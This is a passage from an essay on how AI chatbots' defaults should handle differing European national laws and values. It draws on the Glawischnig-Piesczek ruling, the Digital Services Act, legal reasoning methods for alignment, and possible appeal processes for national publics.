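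But the test is only partly suited to this request, because the margin of appreciation deals with disagreements about morals and policy, and the evidence for the Armenian genocide is the same in every country. Wherever the user lives, a model should describe what happened, explain what deniers claim and say why historians reject those claims. If a national law prevents an accurate answer, the model should tell the user that.

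Some requests remain difficult. A teacher may want a sample of denial for pupils to critique, or a novelist may need a speech for a character. The text could be legal in the country where the user writes it but illegal where somebody later reads it.

### A daughter's marriage

A father asks the model whether his adult daughter should marry a man of another religion. No floor prevents the model from discussing this, though one should prevent it from helping him threaten her. The law doesn't restrict the answer either, because every EU country lets adults of different religions marry in a civil ceremony.

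So there is a European consensus on who gets to decide, but not on whether a mixed marriage is wise. A chatbot that told a devout father that Europe approves of mixed marriages would be presenting a legal freedom as advice. Many people who support his daughter's right to choose would also advise her to marry within her faith.

The answer affects the daughter more than anyone, and she isn't part of the conversation. Her father can ask for advice from a particular perspective, such as the teaching of his mosque or church, and the model can explain that teaching faithfully while making clear that the choice of husband is hers. If he names no perspective, the test doesn't supply one. His country's average opinion would be a poor substitute, since people within a country disagree so much. It would probably be more useful for the model to ask what worries him than to give a verdict.

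### How far does a national rule reach?

Courts have already had to decide whether one country's rule should change what people in other countries see online. In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a comment that a Facebook user had posted in 2016 alongside an article about payments to refugees. Austrian courts found that the comment defamed an Austrian Green politician. After a court in Vienna ordered Facebook to stop spreading the allegations, the company blocked the post only in Austria.

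Austria's Supreme Court asked how far such an order could go. The Court of Justice held that EU law allowed national courts to order three things:

- the removal of identical posts, whoever had written them
- the removal of posts with an equivalent meaning, if the order was specific enough that Facebook would not have to assess each one independently
- removal worldwide, "within the framework of the relevant international law"

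The judges reached the third because the EU directive at issue set no territorial limit on court orders, and so did not rule out worldwide ones. They did not hold that such orders are generally a good idea. Nine days earlier, in a case about Google, they had held that EU law does not require a search engine to remove links worldwide, though it does not forbid a national authority from ordering this.

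According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Facebook and digital rights activists criticised the Austrian ruling, especially because they found the term "equivalent" too vague. Others welcomed it because it held platforms responsible for illegal posts they knew about without making them check every post.

The Digital Services Act (European Union, 2022), which regulates online services, tends to favour orders with a narrower territorial reach. Recital 36 recommends that in cross-border cases an order in principle apply only in the country that issues it, unless the content is illegal directly under EU law or the authority thinks the rights at stake require a wider reach. An order must also state its territorial scope and how to contest it (Prighter, *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*). But recital 31 explains that the Act does not itself regulate how far orders reach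 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman, *Liability of providers of intermediary services*). Much of that is still left to national law.

Giving each country's rules a narrow reach is the better starting point for AI too. If Switzerland and Turkey had each been able to impose their rules on a model worldwide, the model could not have denied or acknowledged the Armenian genocide, even to a user in Portugal.

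A provider can apply a filter or a standing instruction to users in one country, much as Facebook hid a post in Austria. But removing something from the training data of a shared model changes its answers in every country. National rules therefore belong in filters and instructions, while training is better suited to floors that apply in every country.

The analogy with Facebook has limits. A model can rephrase the same claim endlessly, so blocking equivalent answers requires judging each new wording. An order not to accuse a named politician of a particular crime might be specific enough, but an order not to insult the nation would not be. The Act also protects platforms from some liability for what their users post, but under recital 18 that protection does not cover information the provider itself supplies. A chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model, so the provider may struggle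 to claim the protection.

### Which country is the user's?

The second question assumes that a user has one country. But a Hungarian who lives in Vienna might visit Brussels and ask a chatbot, in German, about assisted dying. The laws of at least three countries could matter, and the language suggests a fourth, Germany, which has nothing to do with the case.

| Link to a country | Where it seems most relevant | Weakness |
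| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Rules about what a service may show | Answers could change during a train journey |
| Residence | Schools, health care and family law | The provider may not know it |
| Nationality | Criminal laws that follow citizens abroad | Some people have two, and many would not want to disclose it |
| Language | Tone and local examples | Many languages belong to several countries |

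No single setting works for every request. For the Hungarian in Brussels, Austrian law might determine what care is available at home, Belgian law whether a doctor there may help, and Hungarian law whether a relative risks prosecution. The AI should state which country's law it is describing and ask about other countries when their laws could change the answer. Asking during the conversation is less intrusive than keeping a record of every user's nationality.

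Language is the weakest of the four links, but it is the one a model always has. A provider that relied on language alone would give a Polish family in Lisbon the answers meant for people in Poland.

### Where the analogy fails

The Strasbourg judges defer to national authorities partly because those authorities know their societies and answer to voters. Neither reason applies to an AI provider in San Francisco. A provider can apply to itself the limits that the judges place on states, but it has no good claim to the same deference. If OpenAI chose a default for Hungary and cited the margin of appreciation, it would be claiming discretion that belongs to Hungarians.

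A provider might reply that it has more freedom than a state. A Catholic publisher, for example, may decline to print stories about two mothers, and readers can buy other books. This argument is reasonable for a small company with many competitors, but weaker for a service that people across Europe use to find information. The Digital Services Act also already requires online services to consider users' fundamental rights when they restrict content.

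Another difference is that judges can review a state's reasons for restricting a book. England had to defend its seizure of *The Little Red Schoolbook* in open court, and the judges could examine why Lithuania's authorities objected to the fairy tales. An AI provider can publish its value specification, but most of its training data and many of its decisions stay private. Even its staff may not know why its model rarely gives a child in a story two mothers.

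Outsiders can still test what the model does by requesting the same story a thousand times and counting how often each kind of family appears. This would reveal any pattern of exclusion, whatever its cause, but it wouldn't show whether the provider had a legitimate aim, the question that decided the Lithuanian case.

Courts also hear both sides before they rule on a particular dispute, whereas a provider sets a default in advance for millions of conversations, and nobody has to argue for the people the default disadvantages.

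### Borrowing legal method

Some researchers think that AI developers should copy how lawyers reason rather than particular legal doctrines. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, starts from a problem that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated with a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, an ambulance, or a military truck installed as a memorial. Adding definitions doesn't solve the problem, because their words need interpreting too. Hart answered that words have a settled core of meaning and disputed edges, and that decisions in individual cases gradually clarify the edges.

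A value specification that tells a model to treat families with respect has the same problem. It clearly forbids mocking a child with two mothers, but people could disagree about whether it forbids leaving her family out.

Caputo also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people often agree on a case without agreeing on the reason. Sunstein called such agreements *incompletely theorized*. A Catholic parent and a secular parent might both want a chatbot to write the story with two mothers when a teacher asks for it, the Catholic out of charity towards the child and the secular parent out of a belief in equality.

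The proposal combines the two ideas:

1. People choose general principles that they want a model to follow.
2. A language model generates examples of each principle in use.
3. People mark which examples match what they meant.
4. Researchers look for cases on which people who chose different principles agree, and use those to guide the model.

This method fits Europe well because its publics agree more easily on abstract values than on particular cases. But nobody had tested it when Caputo proposed it. The language model might also generate mostly obvious examples and miss the borderline cases, where guidance is needed most.

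Agreement on cases can still leave minorities out. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) objects that existing methods rely either on small groups inside AI companies or on simple majorities. For example, when Anthropic let members of the public help write a constitution as an experiment, it kept the principles that most participants supported. Caputo proposes giving some principles a higher status so that they protect minorities when values conflict, as constitutional rights do. These principles would work much like floors. It is uncertain how to make a model give them priority, and Caputo calls for experiments.

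A deeper difficulty is deciding which cases are alike. Sunstein conceded that any case resembles any other in countless ways, so reasoning from cases requires some view of which similarities matter. One person may compare a story about two mothers to a story about a child raised by her grandmother, while another may compare it to a lesson about sex. The comparison mostly determines the answer, and Europeans disagree about which comparison to make.

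The essay also covers only common-law countries such as England and the United States, where a single precedent can bind later judges. Most EU countries have civil-law systems, in which a long series of similar decisions carries more weight than any one of them. The civil-law approach may suit a European model better, because similar verdicts from many panels in many countries would be a much stronger basis for a default in 27 countries than one panel's verdict on one story.

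### What would an appeal look like?

A national public that dislikes a model's default has no established way to appeal it, although EU law contains some of what an appeal process would need.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove a user's post to explain why and say how to contest the decision. Independent bodies can also settle these disputes out of court. In Ireland, the media regulator certifies those bodies, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. But these procedures start when a company restricts something a user has posted. A teacher whose chatbot never mentions two mothers has posted nothing and may not notice the omission.

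Rules for the largest services come closer to what she would need. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to fundamental rights and to minors. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

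The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not settled this. A bedtime story usually needs no web search, so it is unclear whether OpenAI must assess how ChatGPT handles requests for one.

A workable appeal would probably have to be collective, because a single story proves little. Suppose a Polish parents' association asked a chatbot for a thousand stories and found that none included a widowed father, a religious family or two mothers. It could send the results to the provider, which would have to publish its reasons or change the default within a fixed time. If the association was still dissatisfied, an independent body could examine the provider's records and repeat the test. Associations with opposing views would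 have the same right to complain, and the floors would limit what any of them could win.

The independent body would also need the power to order a change. Without that power, a provider could reject a complaint as easily as the Commission can reject a "yellow card" objection from national parliaments.
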